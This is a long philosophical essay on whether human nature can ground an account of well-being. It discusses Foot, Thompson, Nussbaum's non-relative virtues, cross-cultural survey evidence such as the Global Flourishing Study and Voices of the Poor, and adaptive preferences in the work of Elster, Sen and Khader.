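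The philosopher John McDowell raised a different problem in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995). He imagines that some wolves acquire reason. One of them can now question its impulse to join the hunt. It agrees that wolves need to hunt together, but it could doze through the chase and still take its share of the meat. The fact that wolves need to hunt together doesn't give this wolf a reason to join in. Levy (2009) similarly allows that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but denies that it can be a foundation for practical rationality or support the traditional virtues.

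Foot answers that part of being rational is responding to certain reasons, including moral ones, and that no further reason can be given for doing what is rational. The second claim is true, but the wolf is asking whether hunting is the rational thing for it to do.

In an appendix to *The Representation of Life*, Thompson says that McDowell has misunderstood Foot, who never meant to prove from biology that people should be just. There could be a species whose members reason only about how to get what they happen to want, and another whose members treat a promise as a reason in itself. We can find out which we are by looking at how we think. We call other people's choices foolish or wrong without first asking what they were after, so we don't appear to reason only about means. Thompson adds that treating justice as a reason is part of what makes us the species we are, and so helps make it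 true that justice is a reason for us. In another intelligent species, justice might be a vice. He concedes that our confidence in such reasons must at some level be "groundless".

This reply is candid, but it considerably weakens the appeal to human nature. If human nature is described this way, someone who wonders whether justice is good for her will learn nothing from it that she didn't already accept.

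Nussbaum tried to do better in "Aristotle on Human Nature and the Foundations of Ethics" (1995), which answers Williams by defending an account of human nature from the inside. One of its examples comes from Plato's *Philebus*. Protarchus, a young man, says he would be happy with a life of the greatest pleasures and nothing else. Socrates points out that without memory or thought he wouldn't know he was enjoying himself, or remember it afterwards, and would be living the life of a shellfish. Protarchus has no reply. He has found out, without learning any new fact about biology, that he doesn't regard such a life as one he could live himself.

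Nussbaum thinks that arguments for practical reason are self-validating. Anyone who considers whether to live without it is using it to decide, which shows that it is already central to her life. It is hard to argue against this consistently. But relying on something to make a decision doesn't show that it is good in itself. A patient who relies on a wheelchair to reach the surgeon may hope never to need it again. Nussbaum's argument also supports only the most general goods. Ana uses practical reason to choose between television channels, and if she chose her whole way of life after careful thought, the argument doesn't count against her.

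### Neutral and evaluative descriptions

These disputes leave the Aristotelian with a dilemma. If she describes human nature neutrally, in terms any biologist would accept, she gets norms she doesn't want. If she describes it in evaluative terms, she can leave those norms out, but she seems to have assumed what she was trying to show. Jordan discusses Scott Woodcock's version of this dilemma, in which Foot's theory either has morally objectionable results or relies on a standard that doesn't come from nature. *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, a chapter in a collection on Foot, describes a related problem, which is that a naturalist who stresses that her norms are objective facts about the species hasn't shown how they guide anyone deciding what to do.

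Aggression is a good test. Male lions that take over a pride usually kill its cubs, which lets the mothers breed again soon. This is how lions live, and it has a function, so by Foot's steps a male that spared the cubs would be defective. Few people will mind that conclusion about lions. But if anthropologists showed that men who raided their neighbours left more children than men who stayed at home, and that human groups had always got land and wives this way, a neutral description of humans would include raiding, and a peaceable man would have a defect. Whether raiding had these benefits is disputed, but the case for peace shouldn't depend on the answer.

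Foot could describe human life in evaluative terms, saying that human beings settle quarrels by talking and that violence is a failure to live as they do. But people have both talked and fought for as long as there have been records, so we can treat talking as the human way and raiding as a lapse only if we already think that talking is better. There are good reasons to think so, since raids leave people dead, injured and afraid, but those reasons concern the victims. If a warlord dies old and admired among his grandchildren, neither description shows that a gentler life would have been better for *him*.

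Deafness is a harder case. Human beings hear, and hearing warns them of danger and lets them talk to one another. On a neutral description, a deaf person therefore has a defect, and most people would accept this if "defect" were meant only in the medical sense. The further conclusion that deaf people have worse lives is unwelcome. Many deaf people deny it, and say they are held back by living among people who can't sign. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, inherited deafness was once so common that hearing people learned to sign as well. The anthropologist Nora Groce talked to elderly islanders who remembered this, and reported in 1985 that deaf people had married, worked and taken part in town life much as others did, and that their neighbours hardly thought of them as handicapped.

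An evaluative description could list communicating, instead of hearing, among the things humans do. The deaf islanders would then have lacked very little. But someone who loves music could put hearing back on the list, even if both people had observed the same facts.

Foot's examples don't settle the case of Martha's Vineyard. When Voorhoeve asked whether losing one's teeth had stopped being a defect now that people can have false ones, she said there was "a certain amount of play". Foxes that move into cities need less speed to find food, so what counts as a defect in a fox may be changing. The zoo animal without fierceness is still defective, because we can't narrow an animal's circumstances as much as we like. Martha's Vineyard seems more like the city than the zoo, since people made their own arrangements there and lived by them for generations. But that is a judgement about which arrangements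 are fit for human beings, and it doesn't come from biology.

Several of Foot's defenders accept that her description of human nature is evaluative and deny that this is a fault. Hacker-Wright complains that readers ignore her statement that the human good is unlike any other and treat her theory as if it rested on an empirical study of human nature. Jordan concedes to Woodcock that Foot's standard doesn't come from typical human behaviour, but says this matters only if she was trying to justify a particular conception of human goodness, which he thinks she wasn't.

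Thompson suggests how we could know such a standard. A person doesn't have to observe herself to know that she is hungry. And because a creature can be hungry only if its kind is capable of hunger, she can infer from her own case that human beings get hungry. A Martian would have to learn this by observing us. Thompson suggests that we may know from within, in a somewhat similar way, what counts as a good reason for a human being, though he claims only to have shown that this is possible. The comparison helps answer critics who think that any appeal to human nature must rest on scientific research. But people rarely disagree about whether they are hungry, whereas Aristotle and Callicles, the character in Plato who thought that justice was a trick of the weak, could both have claimed to know from within that their opposing views of how human beings should live were correct.

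### The comparison with health

A better defence of the evaluative description starts from health. "Healthy" is a term of approval, but a doctor who says that a leg is broken is stating a fact, and she can be wrong about it. Doctors prefer working legs to broken ones, but few people would reject medicine for that reason. If health can be both a value and a matter of fact, perhaps flourishing can be too.

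The American philosopher Christopher Boorse argued in the 1970s that health is a value-free concept. In his view, an organ is healthy if it contributes to survival and reproduction at least as well as is statistically typical for someone of that age and sex. If he is right, facts about health, like other neutral descriptions, don't by themselves show what is good for a person. Infertility is unhealthy by his definition, but a person who wants no children may be glad of it.

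Other philosophers think that we call a condition a disease only if we also think it harmful. The history of medicine supports this view, and also shows how badly such judgments can go wrong. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in the American South, claimed to have discovered a disease that made slaves run away. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. In both cases, doctors mistook what their society disapproved of for a fact about human functioning, much as Aristotle did when he wrote about slaves.

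Encouragingly, evidence helped to correct the second mistake. In a study published in 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, none of them in treatment. She asked experts to rate how well adjusted each man was without telling them which group he belonged to. They rated the two groups about equally and couldn't reliably tell which men were homosexual. Although "well adjusted" is an evaluative term, the ratings didn't match what the psychiatrists expected.

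An evaluative description of human nature needn't be circular. People can start with a description that includes their values, look at how lives go, and find that they were wrong. But Hooker's evidence could change minds only because both sides already more or less agreed about what being well adjusted involved. There is similar agreement that pain, hunger, exhaustion and loneliness are bad for people, so the comparison with health works well in those cases. It gives much weaker support to Aristotle's claim that an active life is better than a comfortable one, because people who disagree about that have no shared standard for judging it.

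To settle the matter, an Aristotelian would need evidence for the active life that her opponents could check. She might look for people who had lived as Ana does and had also spent years studying, building or running something, with the same health, company and contentment in both periods. If nearly all of them thought the active years had been better for them, that would be some evidence that people gain from using their powers. But a desire theorist would point out that this evidence consists entirely of these people's preferences. To answer that objection, the Aristotelian would have to show that the active years had also been better for the few who preferred watching television.

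## Are different cultures answering the same question about the good life?

People who admire an active life and people who admire a comfortable one may lack a shared standard for judging between them. A relativist can go further and deny that their apparent disagreement is real. If an Athenian nobleman and a medieval monk mean different things by "living well", neither contradicts the other, and no evidence could show that one of them is right. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) argued that they do contradict each other. Every society has to cope with death, hunger, property and other people, and she treats each society's ideals as answers to the problems these raise.

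Nussbaum was arguing partly against fellow admirers of the virtues. Alasdair MacIntyre, Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot had all connected virtue with local traditions, though none was plainly a relativist. Nussbaum feared that anyone who wanted to criticise religious intolerance or the treatment of women would conclude that Aristotle could not help. Yet Aristotle was a severe critic of custom. He says that people in general want "not the way of their ancestors, but the good". He cites a law at Cyme under which a prosecutor could secure a murder conviction just by producing enough witnesses from his own family, and he calls such customs stupid.

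### A noise in the clouds

Relativists often say that Aristotle's list of virtues only records what Athenian gentlemen admired. Nussbaum replies that Aristotle frequently remarks that a virtue or vice has no name in Greek and supplies one himself, which he would hardly have needed to do if he had been writing down what his neighbours praised. She reconstructs his method as a series of four steps.

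1. Pick out a sphere of life in which more or less everyone has to choose and act somehow, such as danger, bodily appetite, or the sharing of limited resources.
2. Define a virtue *thinly*, as whatever it is to be reliably disposed to act well in that sphere. Courage is whatever it is to respond well to the danger of death.
3. Collect the fuller, or *thick*, definitions that people have proposed. Greeks once thought courage was a matter of waving swords about, and by Aristotle's time they had a more inward idea of it.
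4. Treat these as rival accounts of one thing, and ask which is best.

The model for this is Aristotle's account of how words get their meaning. People heard a noise in the clouds and called it thunder before anyone could explain it, so the thin definition was "that noise in the clouds, whatever it is". Someone who says Zeus makes the noise and someone who says lightning makes it by suddenly heating the air are therefore talking about the same thing, and the first is wrong. If "thunder" had meant "the noise that Zeus makes", they would have been talking about different things.

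On this account, a virtue applies to people even if their society has no word for it. Anyone who owns something treats others well or badly in how she uses it, so the question of generosity arises for her even if she has never heard of it.

Nussbaum is writing about virtues, and critics of Aristotle's function argument pointed out that acting well might not benefit the person who does it. But the same method can work for well-being. Everyone has a body that may go hungry and relationships that may go badly. We can define a good thinly, as whatever it is to fare well in one of these areas of life, and treat each society's ideal as a rival account of it.

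### Greatness of soul and humility

The relativist's favourite example is *megalopsuchia*, or greatness of soul. Aristotle's great-souled man thinks he deserves great honours, and he does. He dislikes receiving favours, walks slowly and speaks in a deep voice. A Christian would tell him to remember that he is frail and sinful. Humility requires people to think of themselves as small, so the Christian seems to praise the opposite of what Aristotle praised.

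Nussbaum blames the name "greatness of soul", which is biased from the start, just as "mildness of temper" is biased against people who admire fierce anger. If we speak neutrally of the right attitude to one's own worth, Aristotle and the Christian are offering rival accounts of it. Aristotle seems to have seen it this way too, because he describes people who claim less than they deserve and counts this as a fault. Nussbaum adds that the Stoics used the Greek word for indifference to wealth and the body, and Christian writers then adapted it to their own low opinion of earthly life. People with very different beliefs thus carried on one debate over several centuries.

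Two cultures can give conflicting answers to the same question about how to live, even when they use different concepts. Suppose a school inspector praises Ana for rescuing a failing school. An Aristotelian would advise her to accept the praise as her due, while a monk would advise her to thank God and think about the pupils she didn't help. A relativist can object that the Aristotelian is talking about the honours a person has earned, which vary from one person to another, while the monk is talking about her standing before God, where even the best people fall short. But Ana can take only one attitude towards herself that afternoon, so she can't follow both pieces of advice.

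The monk also relies on a factual belief, that human beings inherit sin. If that belief is false, his argument for humility fails for the same reason as explaining thunder by appeal to Zeus. But other people value modesty without believing in sin, perhaps because boasting hurts those who have achieved less. They might agree with Aristotle about every relevant fact and still recommend a different attitude, so the comparison with thunder is much less useful in their case.

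### When a question has several answers

Nussbaum raises this difficulty herself. People trying to explain thunder can all hear it, but people trying to define courage share only the danger and can't observe the right response to it. Even if all societies face the same danger, there may be no single right response, and they may not be looking for one.

Nussbaum's reply allows for a great deal of variety, in ways that are compatible with objectivism. Friends in England and friends in ancient Athens visited each other in different ways, but both could enjoy each other's company and wish each other well, so one general account of friendship fits both. Good choices also depend on circumstances. A navigator who changes course because of a storm is still following a general standard, since anyone in the same weather should do the same. Nussbaum also thinks people should hold even their general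 accounts provisionally and revise them as they learn more.

Nussbaum also concedes that several general accounts of a virtue might survive every criticism, and that there may be no wider account that unites them. She expects only a few to survive, and says it would still be a great achievement to eliminate the others, such as the idea of justice at Cyme or any view of human worth that rests on original sin. But if two accounts of the right attitude to one's own worth survived, Aristotle would have to give up the idea of a single best answer, at least in that sphere.

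This brings Nussbaum close to David Wong, who thinks that human needs rule out many moralities and leave more than one. For Wong, which of the remaining moralities is true for a group's members depends on the group's norms, but Nussbaum doesn't have to say that. If the correct answer is "either pride of Aristotle's kind or secular modesty", it is correct everywhere. A woman who grew up among proud people and became modest would be making no mistake. Her society's approval wouldn't make either attitude good for her, so the judgement would still be stance-independent.

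An expressivist can accept Nussbaum's spheres and thin definitions but say that societies disagree only in attitude about how to face death, like Stevenson's friends who want to eat at different restaurants. The comparison with thunder works only if "acting well" names something people could discover, as they could discover what was making the noise in the clouds. Nussbaum therefore has a good argument against relativists who think that cultures are answering different questions, but an expressivist can agree with nearly all of it.

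### Learned appetites

The objection Nussbaum takes most seriously is that culture shapes experiences themselves, not only people's responses to them. The Epicureans, for example, argued that people who grow up believing a proper meal includes fish and meat come to crave them. They thought romantic ideals had a similar effect on sexual desire. The French philosopher Michel Foucault showed that the Greeks grouped sexual desire with hunger and thirst, as an appetite to master, and cared less about whether a man's partner was male or female than about who took the active part. Nussbaum agrees that it would be naive to treat modern arguments about homosexuality as a continuation of Greek ones.

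The Stoics even claimed that people have to learn that pain is bad. On their account, a newborn baby cries, adults rush to comfort it, and the baby learns from this that something bad has happened. Nussbaum finds this highly implausible, but she accepts much of the rest. She thinks there is no "innocent eye", meaning no way of seeing important human matters free of cultural influence.

She denies that every way of seeing them is therefore equally good, and gives several reasons to think people in different cultures still understand one another.

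- Modern readers of Sophocles' *Antigone* find its ideas about death and womanhood strange, but its characters' choices still move them.
- People from different parts of the world can sit at a table and discuss hunger as a problem they all recognise. In Nussbaum's experience, this usually fails only when someone there holds relativism as a theory.
- Traditional societies that meet a new technology often adopt it to solve a problem they already had.
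- Readers who learn from Foucault that the Greeks thought differently about sex often begin to ask whether their own ideas are sensible.

*Antigone* is weak evidence, since modern readers may be moved by something they have read into the play. The adoption of new technology is better evidence. When parents in a remote district hear of a vaccine and walk a day to get it, they and the doctors who developed it plainly agree that a child's death from measles is bad.

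Nussbaum's account of how to choose between rival views is less reassuring, because it relies partly on human wishes. She says that some ways of thinking about death may fit better than others with our evidence and with "the totality of our wishes for flourishing life". A subjectivist will suspect that the wishes mostly decide which view is best. Nussbaum can answer that people may criticise their wishes too, but she accepts that they have to do so from within human life, with no "Archimedean point", or outside position, from which to check the result. So she can't give Foot's critics the standard of human flourishing they asked for, one that doesn't depend on human values.

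Culture's influence on what people see as good doesn't make the truth about it a matter of custom. A radiologist needs training to see a hairline fracture in an X-ray, but the bone was broken before she looked at it. Culture may sometimes teach people to see what is good for them in the same way. A fracture can be checked independently, such as by whether the patient can walk, but it is difficult to tell when culture has taught people to see what is good for them and when it has misled them.

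### Life without private property

Aristotle objected to abolishing private property partly because nobody would then have anything to be generous with. A critic could reply that generosity doesn't belong on a universal list of virtues, since people could live without private property. Karl Marx went further and argued that communism would remove the need for justice and other "bourgeois" virtues. He saw these virtues as remedies for bad conditions, and thought it would be better to get rid of the conditions.

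Nussbaum leaves it open whether generosity with property should stay on the list. She is more doubtful about abolishing the need for justice or courage, and observes that solving one problem often creates another. People who own nothing, for instance, lose some freedom to do good to others. She also thinks some changes would make a life so different that its good would no longer be a human good, as with an immortal being that needed no food or help.

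Marx's objection is stronger against a list of virtues than against a list of goods. Courage in illness is admirable, but hardly any patient would choose to stay ill to show it. If doctors learned to prevent cancer, people would lose an occasion for courage and be better off. Health would still be good for them. A theory of well-being should therefore begin with what people need and can lose, and treat many virtues as ways of coping with the danger of losing it.

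### Eight areas of common life

Nussbaum lists eight areas in which she thinks human experience overlaps enough for people from different cultures to start a discussion. The list resembles the ten capabilities she later defended.

1. Mortality: everyone dies and, after a certain age, knows it.
2. The body: people are born with bodies whose needs and weaknesses belong to no particular culture.
3. Pleasure and pain: the dislike of bodily pain comes before any teaching.
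4. Cognitive capability: people everywhere want to understand things.
5. Practical reason: people everywhere try to plan their lives and ask how they should live.
6. Early infant development: everyone begins as a hungry baby who depends on others.
7. Affiliation: people feel fellowship with one another and need friendship and love.
8. Humour: people joke and play in every society, though they laugh at different things.

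Nussbaum's evidence is strongest for the body. She quotes the nutrition expert C. Gopalan's observation that Africans and Asians burn calories and use protein just as Europeans and Americans do. No custom can make up for a child's lack of protein. Her evidence about infancy comes partly from psychoanalysis. She reports that Melanie Klein interpreted an event that seemed bizarre to Westerners as a case of universal mourning, and that the anthropologist who had described the event accepted this interpretation. One anthropologist's agreement doesn't prove much, but psychoanalysis isn't needed to show that babies are helpless. Nussbaum admits that she makes her claim about humour "somewhat boldly".

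Even if all eight areas are universal, they only set the topics for discussion. Ana knows that she will die, and in front of her television she eats, laughs, follows the plots and decides what to watch next. An Aristotelian who thinks she could have done better in several of these areas still has to explain why.

### Answers from 200,000 people

In 1987 Nussbaum had to rely mainly on literature, history and the work of anthropologists. Researchers have since surveyed large numbers of people about their lives. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from 202,898 adults in 22 countries and territories on all six inhabited continents. Gallup, the polling company, collected most of the answers in 2023 from samples designed to represent each country's adults, and planned to question the same people every year until 2027. The samples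 ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States.

The main index averages people's answers to twelve questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Two questions cover each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People say, for example, how satisfied they are with their lives, whether they understand their purpose in life, and how often they worry about paying for ordinary expenses.

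Some differences between groups pointed the same way in every country, though their size varied enormously.

| Difference in average score | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Married people compared with divorced people | 0.92 higher (Israel) | 0.10 higher (Argentina) |
| Employed people compared with unemployed people | 1.50 higher (United States) | 0.09 higher (Kenya) |
| People who worship more than once a week compared with people who never do | 2.33 higher (Hong Kong) | 0.15 higher (India) |

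Each of the smallest differences could be due to chance. Adults who remembered being abused in childhood had lower scores in every country where Gallup asked about it (it did not ask in Israel). Other patterns reversed in a few places. More educated people reported higher scores in most countries but lower ones in Hong Kong and Australia. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but 0.39 lower in India and 0.35 lower in Tanzania.

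These reversals are less of a problem for an objectivist than they may seem. Single people are usually younger, and in Tanzania scores mostly fell with age, so the Tanzanian figure may have little to do with marriage. Even if marriage does make people in some countries worse off, customs affect what marriage is like. Having a husband who helps with the children is different from having one who forbids his wife to work. The survey mostly shows which circumstances go with high scores, and those can differ between countries even if the same things are good for people everywhere.

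The regular worshippers belonged to religions that disagree about death, the self and what people owe to God. If each of these religions helps its followers to live well, that fits Nussbaum's suggestion that a question may have several acceptable answers. But VanderWeele and colleagues warn that the comparison is purely descriptive. Healthy and sociable people may find it easier to attend services.

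### Comparing Indonesia with Japan

When VanderWeele and colleagues left out the two questions about money, Indonesia had the highest average, at 8.47, followed by Mexico and the Philippines. Japan had the lowest, at 5.93, and the United Kingdom was third from the bottom, at 6.88. The researchers ask readers not to treat these figures as rankings, because translations differ and people in different countries may use the scale differently. If two women have equally good friendships but one grew up where people think it boastful to give anything a 10, her score will be lower. Such differences matter much less when comparing married and divorced people in the same country, since both groups have probably learned the same habits. Avoiding high numbers doesn't fully explain Japan's low average, because Japan also did badly on questions with just two possible answers.

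The country ranking also depends on which questions the researchers include. With the money questions included, Brazil drops from ninth to fifteenth and Poland rises from eighth to fifth. VanderWeele and colleagues report both rankings and don't decide whether financial security is part of well-being or only a means to it, which is a philosophical question that a larger sample would not answer.

The Philippines came third in both versions. Yet *Demographic variation in symptoms of depression and anxiety* (Bradshaw, Shiba and colleagues, 2026), which used the same survey, found that half the people there had substantial symptoms of depression, the highest proportion in any of the 22 countries. Poland had the lowest, at 14 per cent. Perhaps many Filipinos have warm relationships and a strong sense of purpose but are also often miserable. Or perhaps the questions don't mean quite the same thing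 in the Philippines as in Poland. Only the second explanation would cast doubt on the idea that everyone is answering the same question, and the averages don't show which is right.

### Who chose the categories?

The researchers hold that a person flourishes to the extent that all parts of her life, and the surroundings she lives in, are good. This is a thin definition in Nussbaum's sense, because it leaves open what is good. They accept that ideas of what is good vary between cultures, but think there is a great deal of common ground and that it is a reasonable place to begin. They based the questionnaire on that assumption. The survey can't also prove it, because nobody asked the 202,898 people whether these six areas were the right ones.

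Some of the questions are thin too. One asks people how far it is true that they always act to promote good. A man who thinks doing good means obeying his elders and a man who thinks it means defying them could both give themselves a 10. We could tell from their identical answers that both care about acting well, but not that they disagree about what it requires.

The researchers did consult widely. They began with a set of core questions, asked specialists around the world to suggest others, and invited public comments, which brought replies from more than 150 scholars. They also tried out the survey in every participating country, which probably removed many misunderstandings. But nearly everyone who helped to choose the questions was an academic or a survey expert, and a shepherd in Kenya had little chance to say that something important was missing. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural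 Settings* explains that in earlier work on the same index in five countries, translators started from English questions and local boards checked whether people would understand them. Those checks don't show that people would have asked the same questions themselves.

Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, used the same data to calculate how strongly each pair of the twelve answers goes together once the other ten are taken into account. For example, people with a clear sense of purpose tend to be more satisfied with life, but this connection disappears among people who give the same answers to the other questions, apparently because purposeful people also tend to find what they do worthwhile. When all the countries were taken together, 51 of the 66 pairs had a positive connection after this adjustment,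 and none had a clearly negative one.

Zambelli and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that the twelve items are basic parts of flourishing in every culture. They are right, but it is weak evidence for that idea. Income and health also tend to go together, and that doesn't make income a part of health. The connections show only that people who report doing well in one respect tend to report doing well in others.

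The same analysis found large differences between countries. A model that let each country have its own pattern of connections fitted the data much better than one that gave them all the same pattern. The average correlation between one answer and another was 0.67 in Hong Kong and about 0.22 in Egypt and Kenya, on a scale where 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. Someone in Hong Kong who rates her health highly will probably rate her friendships highly too, while in Egypt her health rating is a poor guide to her friendship rating. Different goods may really be easier to combine in Hong Kong, or more people there may give similar numbers all the way down the list.

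People's answers also don't divide into the six areas as neatly as the questions do. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index* describes a test of the index on 1,217 adults in South Korea, in which happiness, mental health and meaning formed a close cluster. Koreans may not separate these as sharply as the researchers do. These findings show how much of the apparent agreement about the parts of a good life comes from the people who wrote the list, though they don't show that Koreans and Egyptians have different standards of a good life.

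### Asking poor people to describe a good life

Voices of the Poor, a late-1990s World Bank project, avoided some of these problems. Deepa Narayan led teams who asked about 20,000 poor people in 23 countries, mostly in groups, to describe good and bad lives in their own words. The World Bank called it the first large comparative study of poor people's views to use such methods.

*What the Poor Say*, a summary of the findings, reports "a striking commonality of experience" across countries and between town and country, men and women, and old and young. People talked about five things: material well-being, physical well-being, security, freedom of choice and action, and good social relations. They repeatedly mentioned having enough to eat all year round. "We eat when we have, we sleep when we don't", said somebody in Ethiopia. In *Voices of the Poor*, Chambers, Narayan and colleagues emphasise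 that people did not think a good life required much materially.

This is better evidence of a shared question than the Global Flourishing Study provides, because people could bring up whatever they liked. Freedom of choice was one of their five main themes. The study's longer questionnaire includes it, but the twelve-question index does not. Character and purpose account for a third of the index's questions but have no theme of their own among the five. This doesn't show that poor people care less about character, since someone who doesn't know whether her children will eat tomorrow has an obvious reason to talk about food first, especially to visitors from a development bank.

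The researchers also had to sort thousands of remarks into a few groups. A farmer who says he wants his own land might be talking about income, security, freedom or his standing in the village, and another team might have sorted his answer differently. But any reasonable sorting would still include hunger. The study strongly supports Nussbaum's claims about the body and affiliation, but gives much less support to her claims about humour or the desire to understand.

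### Agreement and truth

Even if people everywhere agreed about the parts of a good life, they could still be wrong. For much of history, most societies that kept records accepted slavery, and free men in 1500 would have widely agreed that women were unfit to govern. Nussbaum can't treat agreement as proof, because she wants to criticise opinions like these.

Agreement between cultures is better evidence if people reached it independently and from experience. People who say that hunger is bad have usually been hungry, and those in a fishing village in Ghana didn't get the idea from villagers in Bolivia. The free men of 1500 had no experience of being women, and they had a good deal to gain from their beliefs about women. By this test, the agreement in Voices of the Poor is strong evidence that hunger, insecurity and isolation are bad, since people spoke from experience and what they said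 went against only the interests of the powerful.

A better test of whether societies share a standard would ask people from different societies to judge the same lives. Researchers could collect detailed accounts of real lives, chosen by people from each of several societies, and ask judges in all of those societies how well each life had gone for the person who lived it. They could then correct any factual mistakes, let judges who disagreed talk to one another, and ask again.

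The Aristotelian case would be stronger if people's judgements about how to live converged as they learned more, even judgements about lives that their own customs condemn. It would be stronger still if people who had lived for years under two sets of customs agreed with each other more than their neighbours did. Convergence on the merits of active and comfortable lives would help the case most, because nearly everyone already agrees that hunger is bad.

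A conventionalist should predict that people from different cultures would still judge lives by local custom even if they agreed on every fact. The conventionalist would have a stronger case if migrants began to judge the same lives differently only because they had moved among people with other customs. A society whose members understood friendship but lived just as well without it would be evidence against one of Nussbaum's eight areas.

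Expressivists could accept either result, explaining agreement among the judges by similar human sympathies and disagreement by different ones. Agreement might not help Aristotle either, because judges in every society might care most about whether the person had wanted the life she got. This would suggest that people everywhere are subjectivists about well-being, though they could all be mistaken.

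## Can people be wrong about their own good?

Every theory of well-being allows that people can be mistaken about their own good in some ways. Railton's Lonnie craved milk when he needed clear fluids. A man may look forward to retirement and then hate it, or have a serious illness without noticing. A subjectivist can explain all of these cases, because each person has the facts wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can have what she wants, be contented with it, and still be missing something that would be good for her. Aristotle would say this of Ana, who spent forty years in front of the television, but she had money and could have lived differently. Critics of subjectivism usually start from people who had hardly any choice and seem to have stopped wanting what they couldn't get. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

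### Sour grapes

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. Elster thought that such changes happen unconsciously, because it is unpleasant to want what one can't have. He contrasted them with the deliberate efforts of Stoics and Buddhists to want less. He used the idea to criticize utilitarianism, arguing that if people want only what they have because they are poor, satisfying those wants doesn't show that their society is just.

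The fable of the fox and the grapes doesn't show that the fox is wrong about his own good. The grapes may really be sour. Even if they are sweet, his misfortune is that the vine is too high, and he is probably better off not pining for grapes he can't reach.

Sen found what looks like the same process in a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he reports that 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. No widows chose the vaguer answer, "indifferent", while 45.6 per cent of the widowers did. It is hard to believe that widowers were nearly twenty times as likely to be unwell. Custom required many Hindu widows to live on a sparse diet, and Sen thought the women had quietly accepted their condition.

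The widows' answers alone can't show how ill they were. In 2002 Sen pointed to a comparison that is easier to check. People in Kerala lived longer than people in other Indian states but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar died much younger and reported little illness. Schooling and contact with doctors presumably teach people to recognise what is wrong with them.

This is good evidence that deprived people can underreport their troubles. As Nussbaum explains, Sen concluded that judging development by people's satisfaction favours the status quo. But a widow who doesn't realise she is ill has made a factual mistake, like Lonnie's, and may want to be healthy as much as anyone does. Another widow may have known she was ill and seen no point in telling a stranger.

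### Three cases from India

Nussbaum's cases in *Women and Human Development* concern what women wanted or expected. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She later learned political skills. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men there could move on to better-paid work, but women couldn't, however long they stayed. Jayamma didn't protest. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women with no reliable clean water did not think their conditions were unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

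The women had adapted in different ways. Vasanti surely wanted the beatings to stop, but she didn't believe she had a right to anything better. Jayamma knew what the men earned and thought complaining would change nothing, which may have been true. Only the women in Andhra Pradesh seem not to have wanted anything better, and they had known no other way of living. A subjectivist can therefore agree that Vasanti and Jayamma were badly off, because they lacked things they still wanted, or would have wanted if they'd had any hope of getting them.

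### The argument against subjectivism

Critics need a case in which the want has really gone. Their argument then runs as follows.

1. If a person's good depends entirely on her own attitudes, someone who gets what she wants and is satisfied with her life can't be badly off.
2. Deprivation can lead people to want very little, get it, and be satisfied.
3. Some of these people are badly off all the same.
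4. So a person's good doesn't depend entirely on her own attitudes.

A desire theorist might reject the first premise by counting satisfied wants. A woman who wants ten things and gets them all has fewer satisfied wants than one who wants a hundred and gets eighty. But adding up satisfied wants gives the wrong answer for Parfit's addict, who satisfies a strong desire for the drug every morning and gains nothing. A more promising view is that what matters is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts.

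This reply works well in some of the cases that critics use. Ribić (2022), in *Martha Nussbaum's theory of social justice*, retells Nussbaum's example of women in rural Bangladesh who told pollsters they were satisfied with their education, although they had less schooling and less food than the men. In Nussbaum's source, Martha Chen's *A Quiet Revolution*, development workers offered literacy classes, but few women were interested. The workers then met with the women in groups to discuss the women's lives and what education had done for women elsewhere, and many began to want it. An informed-desire theory implies that literacy was good for these women before they wanted it, because they would have wanted it had they known what it could do for them.

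Suppose a woman, Leela, grew up in a family where women eat last and leave the best food for the men. She knows what a doctor would say about her diet, and she has met women who eat with their husbands. But she believes that she matters less than her brothers, and she wants no more than she gets. The subjectivist can't simply correct this belief, because an informed-desire theory may use only non-evaluative facts, and "Leela matters as much as her brothers" is an evaluative claim.

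Sumner's theory also allows the reply that Leela's satisfaction doesn't count because it isn't autonomous, since her family trained her to defer. But every upbringing trains people to want things, and so does a school that teaches girls to be ambitious. The subjectivist can't prefer the school just because ambition is better for girls. The subjectivist could instead ask whether Leela would keep her attitude after learning how she came to have it. If Leela found out that the custom began because it suited the men, she might be indignant, or she might not care.

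Even if Leela shrugs, the subjectivist can point out that an underfed woman feels weak and can't do many things she wants to do. To rule out this reply, the critic has to imagine that Leela's deprivation affects nothing else she cares about. That is barely possible if she lacks food. It is easier if she lacks the vote or poetry, but then it is less obvious that she is badly off. The third premise is therefore most convincing in cases where a subjectivist can agree that the person is badly off without accepting the conclusion.

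### Where a preference came from and what it is for

Philosophers define an adaptive preference in two main ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains that Elster considers the fox's preference for going without the grapes faulty because he formed it without reflection when he found that he couldn't have them. Nussbaum considers it faulty because going without the grapes is a worse option for him.

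Elster's definition of adaptive preferences includes too much. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish when they find they can't, and are probably better off for it. Many people also come to love a town they moved to only because they couldn't afford another. Preferences can also be harmful without any deprivation behind them, as when a man with every advantage drinks himself to death.

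The philosopher Serene Khader gave a more careful definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), reserving the term for preferences that meet three conditions.

- They are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing.
- She formed them in conditions that don't support flourishing.
- She might well give them up after examining them and living in better conditions.

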